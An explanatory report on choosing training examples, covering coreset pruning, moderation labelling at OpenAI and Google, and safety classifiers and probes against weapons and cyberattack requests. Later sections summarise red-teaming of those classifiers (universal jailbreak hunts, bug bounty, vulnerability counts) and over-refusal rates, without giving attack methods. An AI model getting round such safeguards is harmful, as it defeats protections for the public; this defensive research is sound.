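Keeping only hard examples works badly when the kept set is small. Zheng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (2022) using the forgetting score, which counts how often a network learns an example and later gets it wrong. Keeping the 70% of CIFAR-10 with the highest scores gave 95.4% accuracy. Keeping only the top 10% gave 34.0%, while a random 10% gave 79.0%.

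*Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) gives figures for entropy, one of the measures used in uncertainty sampling:

| Share kept | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, by entropy | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 72.2% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 92.1% | 70.3% | 70.8% |
| 30% | 90.9% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 10% | 79.1% | 66.5% | 52.3% | 39.0% |

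Entropy's small leads on ImageNet are weak evidence that it beats random selection. A second set of runs with random selection, using different training software, scored 73.4% and 71.7% at the two larger sizes, ahead of entropy at both. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) likewise argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable when 30% or less of the data remains.

Zheng and colleagues blame poor coverage. Easy images tend to be typical ones, so discarding them empties the most densely populated parts of the dataset. They measured the distance from each test image to the nearest kept image, using a network's internal features. With 70% of CIFAR-10 kept, the average distance was about the same for random and hard selections. With 10% kept, it was 0.589 for random selection and 0.631 for selection by forgetting score.

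Their alternative, coverage-centric selection, divides the range of difficulty scores into equal bands and takes the same number of examples from each. If a band has too few examples, the rest of its share goes to the other bands. Suppose a dataset has 200 hard examples, 1,800 medium ones and 8,000 easy ones, and the developers can keep 900:

| Selection | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
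| Random | 18 | 162 | 720 |
| Hardest first | 200 | 700 | 0 |
| Coverage-centric | 200 | 350 | 350 |

The coverage-centric set still has 11 times as many hard examples as the random one. With 10% of CIFAR-10 kept, coverage-centric selection raised accuracy from 34.0% to 85.7%. Its best version beat random selection by 7.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues used the same remedy, dividing images into bands by their distance from the boundary. On ImageNet-1K, this raised accuracy by 0.4 points when 30% of the images were kept and by 7.7 points, to 59.1%, when 10% were kept. Targeting and coverage therefore worked better together than either alone, and coverage mattered more when fewer images were kept.

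### Wrong labels, exceptions and rare classes

Swayamdipta and colleagues found with dataset cartography that an example with the wrong label usually looks hard. If 1% of a dataset's labels are wrong and all of them are among the hardest 10% of examples, keeping only that 10% leaves a training set with 10% wrong labels. One of the rankings that Zheng and colleagues tested, area under the margin, was originally a way to find mislabelled examples, so developers who use it to keep the hardest examples first are keeping those with the most suspect labels.

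The boundary coreset has the same problem. If the original network predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, the algorithm counts the prediction as a mistake and records a distance of zero steps. The image then goes into the coreset, even if it is a typical picture far from any boundary.

Coverage-centric selection deals with this by discarding a set share of the hardest examples before dividing the rest into bands. But some of the discarded examples may be valuable. In the earlier shape-and-colour problem, a network that classifies by colour gets the 10 conflicting pictures wrong with high confidence, so a ranking that uses the labels puts them among the hardest. Keeping the hardest 100 of the 1,000 pictures would preserve all 10 and raise the colour rule's training error from 1% to 10%. Discarding the hardest 1% first could remove all 10.

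A ranking that uses the labels can find confident mistakes that uncertainty sampling misses. But the difficulty score alone doesn't show whether a picture is mislabelled or is a correctly labelled exception to a shortcut the classifier learned, so somebody has to check the labels of the hardest examples before deciding what to do with them.

Pruning can also leave some classes with too few examples. If photographs of snakes are mostly easy and photographs of dogs are mostly hard, keeping the hard ones removes most of the snakes. Sorscher and colleagues found that every ranking they tested on ImageNet increased the imbalance between classes and reduced accuracy, so they limited the imbalance in all their ImageNet experiments. With that limit in place, a preliminary check found no large differences in how pruning affected individual classes. But ImageNet's classes start out roughly equal in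 size, so this is only weak evidence that pruning is safe for a dataset in which one class is very rare.

The accuracy figures above all come from test images of the same kind as the training images, so they don't show how pruning affects accuracy under a distribution shift.

### When labels or rankings are unreliable

The 2022 theory assumed correct labels. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the analysis to labels from an imperfect source, such as an earlier model. It proves that with a very large dataset and an accurate ranking, it is best to keep hard examples if the labels are good and easy examples if the labels are poor.

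The two-input picture shows why. Suppose the labels come from a line tilted 10° from the true boundary. The wrong labels all lie between the two lines, so they make up 5.6% of the whole dataset but half of the labels within 10° of the true boundary.

In simulations of four cases, Dohmatob and colleagues compared selecting hard examples with selecting random ones at every size. Keeping a small set of hard examples was best only when data was plentiful and the labels were good. Otherwise, keeping all the examples was better.

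They also tested the theory on ImageNet by having a network label the images and choose which to keep. Keeping easy images worked better when the network had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million, and gave accuracy close to that of a network trained on the true labels. This agrees with the theory, but the larger training set also improved the network's labels and its ranking of the images, so the experiment can't separate these effects from that of having more data.

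Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, calculated how many examples to keep when the labels and the ranking are both perfect. With far more examples than inputs, the answer for a linear classifier that minimises squared error is about 2N. For N = 1,000 and P = 100,000, his equations give these approximate errors:

| Training set | Error |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 examples | 2.4% |
| 2,000 random examples | 21% |
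| The 2,000 hardest examples | 0.27% |
| 2,000 examples in thin bands close to the boundary, but not on it | 0.23% |

The large gain over the full dataset comes partly from using squared error, which penalises the classifier unless it outputs exactly 1 or −1 for each example. A linear classifier can't do this when some examples are much further from the boundary than others. Keeping only examples at nearly the same distance from it avoids this problem, which is why thin bands do slightly better than the hardest examples. The error then falls at a rate of 1/P, which is also the best rate any method could reach with the full dataset. Pruning lets this learner match that rate, but a learner with a more suitable loss function might need pruning much less.

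The perfect ranking is an even stronger assumption, because anyone who could rank examples by their distance from the true boundary would already know where the boundary is. In practice, developers rank examples with a probe or an existing model, and its mistakes limit how much data they can usefully prune.

Dohmatob found that when inputs far outnumber examples, keeping the easiest 54% is best, but the benefit is tiny. With 100 inputs per example, it reduces the error from 47.5% to 47.1%. If the ranking is poor, keeping everything is better. The advantage of hard examples also does not extend to every kind of learning. When the model predicts a number and its training labels come from the right rule, keeping everything is best, even if the labels contain some random noise.

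### Small sets of difficult problems for language models

Dohmatob and colleagues also used their theory to explain a disagreement about how to fine-tune language models on mathematics. They compiled other researchers' results for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model solved 16.5% of the 2024 problems before fine-tuning. It solved 50.2% after training on 114,000 worked solutions, 53.3% after training on a different set of 59,000, and 56.7% after training on 1,000 examples selected from those 59,000.

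On the hardest AIME problems, the model generally did better when trained on more examples. It scored 28.4% with 1,000 examples, 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. Dohmatob and colleagues suggest that the model was already good at most of the competition's problems, so a few difficult examples were enough to refine its ability, but that it was still weak on the hardest ones and needed more data.

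This explanation is plausible but untested. They didn't measure the quality of the model's solutions separately for the two groups of problems, although under their theory that quality should determine the result. The training sets also came from different sources. On the hardest problems, training on one set of 114,000 examples gave a score of 47.9%, lower than training on the set of 10,000, so something besides size and difficulty clearly mattered.

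The 1,000 selected examples are the closest equivalent to a pruned dataset, but they were chosen for quality and variety as well as difficulty. Dohmatob and colleagues quote no results for 1,000 examples chosen at random from the same 59,000, so their figures can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing difficult problems.

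## Content moderation with few expert labels

A moderation system handles far more text than people can label, and nearly all of it is harmless, so developers must choose a small part of the real traffic to label. In 2022 OpenAI described a method for doing this, and in 2025 Google published a different one. Both mainly select examples near the classifier's decision boundary, but OpenAI's also selects some traffic at random.

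### OpenAI's three streams of examples

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. The classifier scores each text separately on eight categories. Five are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three cover the most severe cases, such as hateful threats. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At those rates, people would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 about self-harm, and nearly 600,000 to find 100 hateful threats.

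OpenAI's team therefore chose texts in three stages:

1. Draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information and score every text with the latest classifier.
2. Select texts from this sample in three ways: at random, at random from those that score above a threshold in some category, and by uncertainty sampling.
3. Combine the selections and reduce the dominance of large groups, by weighting each group of texts with the same metadata by the square root of its size. A group of 10,000 then counts ten times as much as a group of 100, not a hundred times.

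People label the result, the team retrains the classifier, and the process starts again.

The high-scoring texts include undesired content that the classifier already recognises and harmless content that it wrongly flags. Only the random stream can include undesired content that scores close to zero. It also keeps part of the training data in line with real traffic, which is the reason Markov and colleagues give for using it. But random sampling finds rare failures very slowly. Ten thousand random prompts would include about four on self-harm, and the classifier might already recognise all of them.

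### A test with equal numbers of labels

Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the team scored 500,000 production texts and added about 2,000 of them to the training set. The table shows how much undesired content each method found:

| Category | Random selection | Three streams | Ratio |
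|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12 |

The ratios for the rarest categories are imprecise. If the percentages describe the roughly 6,000 texts that each method added, the figure for hateful threats under random selection is based on about two texts.

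The three-stream classifier also improved more in every category. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of a classifier's flags are correct as the threshold falls and it catches more of the category. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the category's share of the data. Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories, but such a gain is less impressive when the starting score is close to zero. The validation set had about 5,500 production texts. A random sample of that size would contain about five on self-harm, so unless the team had enriched the set with undesired content, the scores for rare categories were very noisy.

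Still, both methods used the same number of labels from the same traffic, so this is better evidence for targeting than most deployed systems provide. The team didn't test the streams separately, so the result doesn't show which one produced the gain. Much of the gain may have come from finding more positive examples, as in Lewis and Gale's experiments with news headlines. Comparing the mixture with high-scoring texts alone would have shown whether examples near the boundary added anything.

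### Real traffic and written examples

Markov and colleagues also trained classifiers on three increasingly large datasets and tested them on production traffic. These are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Training data | Hate | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.490 | 0.063 |
| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.532 | 0.086 |
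| Plus 60,000 labelled production texts | 0.843 | 0.640 | 0.621 |

The synthetic examples hardly helped the classifier detect self-harm content, while a slightly smaller number of production texts raised the score sevenfold, so quantity can't easily explain the difference. The public datasets mostly contained short texts from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, whereas OpenAI's customers sent much longer prompts, often with worked examples.

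For hate, the synthetic examples helped more because they corrected a shortcut. An early version of the classifier had confidently labelled "black women." as hateful. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a "black blanket", which made it harmless. As with counterfactual pairs, neither the insult nor the group alone was enough to predict the label.

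Uncertainty sampling would have missed this confident mistake, but the team also looked for such errors in other ways. People tried to break each new version before release, and found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. To show which words the classifier relied on, a program deleted words from training texts for as long as the score stayed high. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining words and phrases were plausible signs of unsafe content, and the team reviewed the rest by hand.

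Markov and colleagues found that adding large amounts of unchecked synthetic text made their classifier worse. They used GPT-3 to generate twice as many examples as they had labelled, and gave each one the label its prompt was meant to produce. They suspect that wrong labels outweighed any benefit, since they already had a large and carefully labelled dataset. GPT-3 is a 2020 model, though, and Anthropic and Google later trained classifiers for dangerous requests mainly on generated text.

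### Google's pairs of similar advertisements

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google's advertising division trains language models to detect unsafe advertisements. Their example is clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the advertisements in production traffic. The method works as follows:

1. Give a language model a description of clickbait and have it label a large pool of advertisements.
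2. Group similar advertisements into clusters, treating those labelled clickbait and those labelled benign separately.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, pick pairs of advertisements that are close together but have opposite labels.
4. Have experts label both members of each pair.
5. Use some of the expert labels to evaluate the model and the rest to fine-tune it, then return to step 1 with the new model. Stop when its agreement with the experts no longer improves.

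No advertisement belongs to both kinds of cluster, but the areas the clusters cover can still overlap.

Suppose the model labels "See why homeowners are switching to this heater" as clickbait and "See why homeowners choose our heater" as benign. If the experts agree with both labels, the true boundary lies between these two similar ads. If they call both benign, the model's boundary is in the wrong place, and fine-tuning can move it. Drawing pairs from many clusters keeps the experts from spending all their time on near-copies of one ad.

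Like other searches along a model's boundary, the method can miss some of the model's errors. If the first model labels every example of some kind of clickbait as benign, there may be no nearby clickbait cluster for those examples to overlap, and the experts won't see them. This could happen often, because the first model hasn't been trained on the task and misses much of the clickbait.

### Cohen's kappa

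Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of examples on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same number of each label at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two experts label 100 advertisements:

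| | Second expert: clickbait | Second expert: benign |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: clickbait | 6 | 4 |
| First expert: benign | 4 | 86 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 advertisements, so p₀ = 0.92. Each calls 10% clickbait, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. If each had called half of the advertisements clickbait, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

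Higher raw agreement can come with a lower kappa. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compares a language model's safety labels with people's on two datasets. The labels matched on 91.9% of examples in the first, for a kappa of 0.838, and on 93.0% in the second, for a kappa of only 0.766. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50% on the first dataset and 70% on the second.

### How much of the gain came from targeting

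In their experiments, Krause and Chang replaced about 100,000 training examples with fewer than 500, and the model's agreement with experts rose by as much as 65%. In a blog summary with the same title, joejoe1313 (2025) reports 250 to 450 expert labels over five or six rounds and an improvement of 55% to 65% for a model with 3.25 billion parameters.

That is a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The experiments don't demonstrate the 10,000-fold reduction in the paper's title, which Krause and Chang claim only for production systems that use larger models. The experiments also give little reason to expect the same gain from a much smaller model. Redwood's injury classifier, with about a tenth as many parameters, hardly learned to fit its adversarial examples.

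A 65% rise in kappa can also correspond to a much smaller rise in accuracy. With the proportions in the worked example, raising kappa from 0.34 to 0.56 would reduce disagreements from about 12 in 100 to 8.

The comparison simultaneously changed the number of labels, how the team chose the advertisements, and who labelled them. The 100,000 labels came from crowd workers and the smaller set from experts, so better labels could account for much of the improvement. A fairer control would have experts label an equally balanced set of advertisements chosen without regard to the boundary. A random set of 450 would be a poor control because fewer than five would be clickbait.

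Agreement on the selected pairs also doesn't measure performance on ordinary traffic. The pairs resemble the new model's training examples more than the old model's, so any comparison based on them would favour the new model.

### Label quality near the boundary

Crowd workers' mistakes can outnumber the correct labels for a rare class, even in a large random dataset. If 1,000 of 100,000 advertisements are clickbait, and workers catch all of them but also flag 2% of the benign ones, they add 1,980 false positives. About two-thirds of the advertisements labelled clickbait are then benign.

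Labeling mistakes are more likely in a set of close pairs, and each one harms the model more. If an expert reverses both labels in the heater example, the model learns a boundary between two nearly identical texts with the classes on the wrong sides. With only a few hundred labels, there may be no other examples nearby to correct the error.

One of the two ways OpenAI's team checked its labels was a regular audit. For each category, auditors reviewed ten texts that workers had labelled undesired, to find false positives, and ten that the classifier gave a probability above 50% of being undesired, to get an idea of what the workers had missed. They then calculated the workers' F score on these texts, because accuracy is misleading for rare categories.

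For the second check, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. The team flagged every text whose label the model contradicted. Auditors then checked a random sample of the flagged texts, and if more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, workers relabelled all the flagged texts. This takes more work than deleting them, but it preserves correctly labelled exceptions to whatever shortcut the model has learned.

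### Evidence from outside the two companies

Both accounts come from the systems' developers, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests. Markov and colleagues withheld their production test data for privacy and legal reasons but released a separate set of labelled texts. Google says in its advertising safety report for 2025 that it blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements and stopped more than 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the advertisements Google caught, so it doesn't give the false negative rate.

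Three papers relate to parts of Google's method, but none replicates it. *RED-CT* (2024) is the closest in design. A language model labels a pool of texts, and experts relabel the texts in each class that the model is least confident about. Unlike Google's method, RED-CT also uses the model's other labels to train a smaller classifier, giving less weight to doubtful ones.

*Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) supports the emphasis on expert labels. The task was to match known software vulnerabilities with the techniques attackers use. Adding labels from a language model slightly improved results on common techniques but made them worse on rare ones. The language model's agreement with the experts was only 0.39. The trained classifier already agreed with them slightly more, so it had nothing to learn from the new labels. Every measure was still improving as the expert-labelled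 set grew from 725 to 972 examples.

Cheap labels can still be useful. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) identifies conditions in which a mix of low-quality and high-quality labels works better than spending the whole budget on either kind. Google's comparison of crowd labels with expert labels does not rule out such a mix.

### When experts disagree

Experts who understand a policy can still disagree about an advertisement. A second look will resolve the disagreement if one of them made a mistake. But if they keep disagreeing about the same kind of advertisement, the policy probably doesn't define the boundary clearly enough for more labels to locate it, and someone has to decide what the policy should be.

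OpenAI's team met regularly to review ambiguous texts and cases where outside workers and its own auditors disagreed, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. Markov and colleagues also found that dividing categories by severity reduced disagreement. Workers no longer have to decide whether a derogatory stereotype is as bad as a call for violence, because each has its own subcategory.

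Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of how well a model can do, but it isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose there are two possible labels, and two experts each depart from the intended policy on a random 10% of cases. They will agree with each other 82% of the time, while a model that followed the policy perfectly would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

Some disagreement comes from different values or experience, and clearer instructions may settle it only by choosing one side. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hate speech in which agreement between the researchers, amateurs and experts was 14%, mostly because the researchers saw hate speech where the others did not. A majority vote would erase such differences. They also cite work that trained classifiers on each person's labels separately. These classifiers did at least as well as those trained on a single combined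 label, and their uncertainty tracked how much people disagreed.

*AgentAuditor* (2025), which tests automated judgements of AI agents' safety, keeps well-written but unclear cases under a third label, "ambiguous". That works for a test set, but a system that must decide whether to run an advertisement still needs a rule for ambiguous cases, such as sending them to a person.

### When the policy or the traffic changes

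The correct label depends on whose policy applies, so a change of policy moves the true boundary. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI point out that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their definitions but might be acceptable in fiction. Their classifier beat Perspective API, an older moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on texts labelled under OpenAI's definitions. Perspective scored higher on Jigsaw's dataset of toxic comments, even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on half of that dataset's training examples.

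Policies also change within one company. Search Engine Land reports that Google updated its advertising policies 35 times in 2025. Suppose a policy bans promises of guaranteed weight loss, and an update extends the ban to before-and-after photographs. Some old labels are now wrong, and the classifier may be confident about those advertisements because they were far from the old boundary, in which case searching near that boundary wouldn't find them. Google's method could start again with a new description of the banned content, which would change the first model's labels and therefore where the method searches.

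At one minute per label, experts could review a training set of 450 examples in under eight hours, while reviewing 100,000 would take almost 1,700 hours. But if the boundary has moved, examples chosen to mark the old one may be of little help in locating the new one, so the experts would probably need new pairs as well.

When only the traffic changes, the old labels remain correct but may no longer cover the inputs that arrive. OpenAI's team repeatedly samples recent texts for the training set, and it adjusted the balance between the three streams as the traffic changed. Because retraining takes time, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a faster approach, in which a program retrieves relevant examples and adds them to a language model's prompt. They report that this lets Google start enforcing against a new kind of violation within days. A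 new expert label can affect decisions before retraining, but presumably only for advertisements similar enough to the labeled example for the program to retrieve it.

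## Anthropic's and Google's classifiers for dangerous requests

Anthropic has a language model write its training examples, whereas OpenAI's moderation team and Google's advertising division picked theirs from real traffic. Anthropic's classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and requests for such help share much of their vocabulary with ordinary science. Google DeepMind has a similar problem with cyberattacks, because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

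### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two classifiers that guard a language model. One reads the user's message. The other reads the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both learn from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless categories:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them.
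2. Another language model removes any refusals from this text.
3. A program varies the form of the examples while keeping their meaning, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them.
4. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and replies, which came from contractors and not from users' conversations.
5. The team fine-tunes a language model to tell the two classes apart.

The rules supply the labels, so nobody has to label each example. When the policy changes, the team can edit the rules and generate new data. But some of the generated text may not match its label, a problem OpenAI's moderation team had probably found earlier. Sharma and colleagues had much better language models, but they also warn that stray refusals and off-topic replies can degrade a classifier.

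### Marking the permitted side of the boundary

A simplified version of the rules for chemical weapons shows how they describe both sides of the true boundary:

| Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|
| Listing common medications | Acquiring restricted chemicals |
| Explaining the properties of household chemicals | Purifying restricted chemicals |
| Explaining high-school chemistry | Scaling up production of restricted chemicals |

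Both columns are about chemistry, so a classifier can't separate them by subject. The entries come from separate lists and don't form matched pairs, unlike the prompts in HaloGuard.

The full harmless list has three groups. The first is harmless chemistry, such as fireworks chemistry, laboratory safety and even "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons. The second is harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to make counterfeit money. These count as harmless because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. The third is everyday requests, such as gardening advice.

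Several entries in the third group reuse words from the harmful rules in an innocent sense. The harmful rules cover purification, scaling up production and release systems for weapons. The harmless list includes purifying natural gas, scaling up agricultural production and developing release systems for a computer program. A classifier that relied on those words would misclassify these examples, as with OpenAI's "black blanket" sentences. Sharma and colleagues don't explain why they chose these entries, but the overlap looks deliberate.

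Classifiers did best when the team fine-tuned them from a model that had only been pretrained. Starting from a model with safety training gave worse results, probably because such a model may already have a boundary that treats every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the classifiers' rules make a finer distinction.

### From 44% to 0.38 percentage points

Sharma and colleagues prioritised robustness in their prototype. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, only one report had sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions, and it benefited from a software fault. A later summary, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, records one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme, which may be the same case.

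The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, far too much for practical use. Two later versions did much better:

| | Prototype | Improved version | Chemical weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The same | Chemical weapons only |
| Model fine-tuned as the classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
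| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | about 44% | about 1.74% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

The chemical weapons version blocked over 95% of held-out attempts to get around it, while the model it guards blocked 14% on its own. The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Another sample of that size could have given 0.2 or 0.5 points.

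The middle column suggests that most of the fall didn't depend on narrowing the subject. But it can't be attributed to harmless data, because the team also changed the underlying model, the thresholds, the amount of training data and the variety of augmentation. The paper also describes the harmless rules inconsistently, as much expanded since the prototype in one place and as newly included in another. The team presumably chose to accept some of the prototype's refusals, since its thresholds favoured robustness.

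For the chemical weapons version, the team chose the thresholds that caught the most harmful attempts within set limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers were allowed to add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives in longer conversations and flag at most 5% of single questions. On a benchmark of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, they were allowed to add at most 5 percentage points.

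### What the harmless rules contributed

One experiment better isolates the effect of the harmless rules. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the synthetic examples from those rules but kept the pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful requests, probably because developers have to limit false positives. Suppose ordinary chemistry questions score up to 0.7, so the threshold has to be above 0.7 to let them through. A harmful request that scores 0.6 then gets through as well. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the ordinary questions' scores to 0.2 or below, the developers can lower the threshold to 0.3 and catch the harmful request, even though its score is still 0.6.

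The experiment doesn't show that these examples were better than other harmless text. The team apparently didn't replace them with an equal amount of ordinary text, so the classifiers trained without them also had less training data.

The team also tested leaving out each of the three groups in turn. Leaving out any group made the classifiers worse, especially the classifier that reads replies, and no single group mattered most for both. Harmless chemistry is closest to the true boundary, but the classifiers also needed examples from well outside chemistry, so the harmless rules helped partly by broadening coverage.

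Developers can also update the rules to correct a classifier's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, the team found which harmless subjects an earlier version tended to block, added them to the rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced false positives. Like adversarial data collection, this procedure finds places where the model's boundary is wrong, but the errors here are false positives, and the team addresses each one with a whole category of new examples.

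### Harmless examples that came too close

Some examples near the boundary hurt performance. For the prototype, the team had a language model generate attempts to get past the classifiers, and balanced them with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. When the team used them, the two kinds together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

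Sharma and colleagues report that this data improved the prototype, but they left it out of the chemical weapons version after preliminary experiments showed that the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. The question about international law has an obvious label despite its subject, but the language model presumably also wrote examples whose labels were doubtful. The team advises checking that harmless examples don't approach the classification boundary, which must mean the true boundary between harmful and harmless requests rather than the one the classifier has learned.

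Many of the generated attempts didn't get an answer to the harmful question, and training on these made the classifiers worse. The team therefore compared each reply with one from an unguarded model and kept only the attempts whose replies contained similar information.

False positives were also much more common near the true boundary. On a sample of chemistry conversations from WildChat, the guarded model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase they added on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the MMLU exam set and 26% of those from GPQA, a harder, graduate-level set.

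A low average refusal rate can therefore hide a high rate for chemists. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry, because larger classifiers generally made fewer of them at the same robustness. But they compared the sizes at only 20% robustness, so the improvement might differ at the level a deployed system needs.

### More data and more varied data

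Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on different amounts of training data and measured how many harmful attempts each caught at a fixed false positive rate. Classifiers trained on larger subsets caught substantially more. Since all the subsets came from the same mixture, this shows that more data helps, but not whether targeted examples help more than others.

The augmentation test is more informative about variety. The team used a quarter of the usual training text and increased the number of ways it varied the examples. Classifiers generally caught more attempts as that number grew. The amount of text seems to have stayed the same throughout, and if it did, the gain came from variety rather than volume. The rephrased examples keep the meaning and label of the originals, so they train the classifier to ignore differences that don't matter, whereas counterfactual pairs train it to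 recognize small differences that do.

The classifier that reads messages usually caught fewer attempts when they used forms of augmentation absent from training, but the gap was smaller for larger models. The classifier that reads replies did better on these attempts than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the replies weren't of a new kind, even though the messages were, and that some of the unfamiliar forms led the guarded model to write worse replies, which were easier to recognise. The result for replies is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is robust to a distribution shift.

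### Constitutional Classifiers++

The next version improved mainly by changing what the classifiers read and how they worked together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some harmful replies look innocent when read without the request. More examples near the boundary can't solve this for a classifier that sees only the reply, because the same reply may need different labels for different requests.

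They therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the request. To build it, they applied their existing message classifier to whole exchanges, with no new training method. To reduce computation, they then had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass about 10% to a larger one. The final system instead screens with a probe, a very small classifier that reuses the guarded model's computations, and passes on about 5.5%.

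The team paid people to attack each system and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
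| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses much less compute than the first. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because the vulnerability counts are so small. If it were no more robust than the first, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes the queries were independent, which they weren't.

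Cunningham and colleagues contrast their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of the difference doesn't come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. A likely cause is a stricter limit on refusals. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the older design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, well below the limits that Sharma and colleagues had allowed. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier.

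One change did deal with labels near the boundary. Two conversations may start with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one may go on to something harmful. If every token (a word or part of a word) takes the label of its whole conversation, the shared opening is harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and training pushes the prediction there towards 50%. When training the probe, the team gave each token's error this weight:

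w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens. The sum runs over the tokens in the conversation, and τ controls how uneven the weights are. With τ = 1, a token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe can then give the opening of a harmful conversation low scores with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation still incurs a large one. Both the weighting and the averaging reduced the share of harmful exchanges that the probe missed.

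The probe trained on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding the rest didn't improve it. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that targeted synthetic data could teach the intended boundary and reduce false positives, but leave this to future work.

### Google's probes and their hard negatives

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. As a language model reads a text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token. A probe takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each token's numbers by a set of learned weights and averages the results:

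score = (1/n) × Σ w · x_j

Here n is the number of tokens, x_j is the list of numbers for token j, and w is the weights. If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the request.

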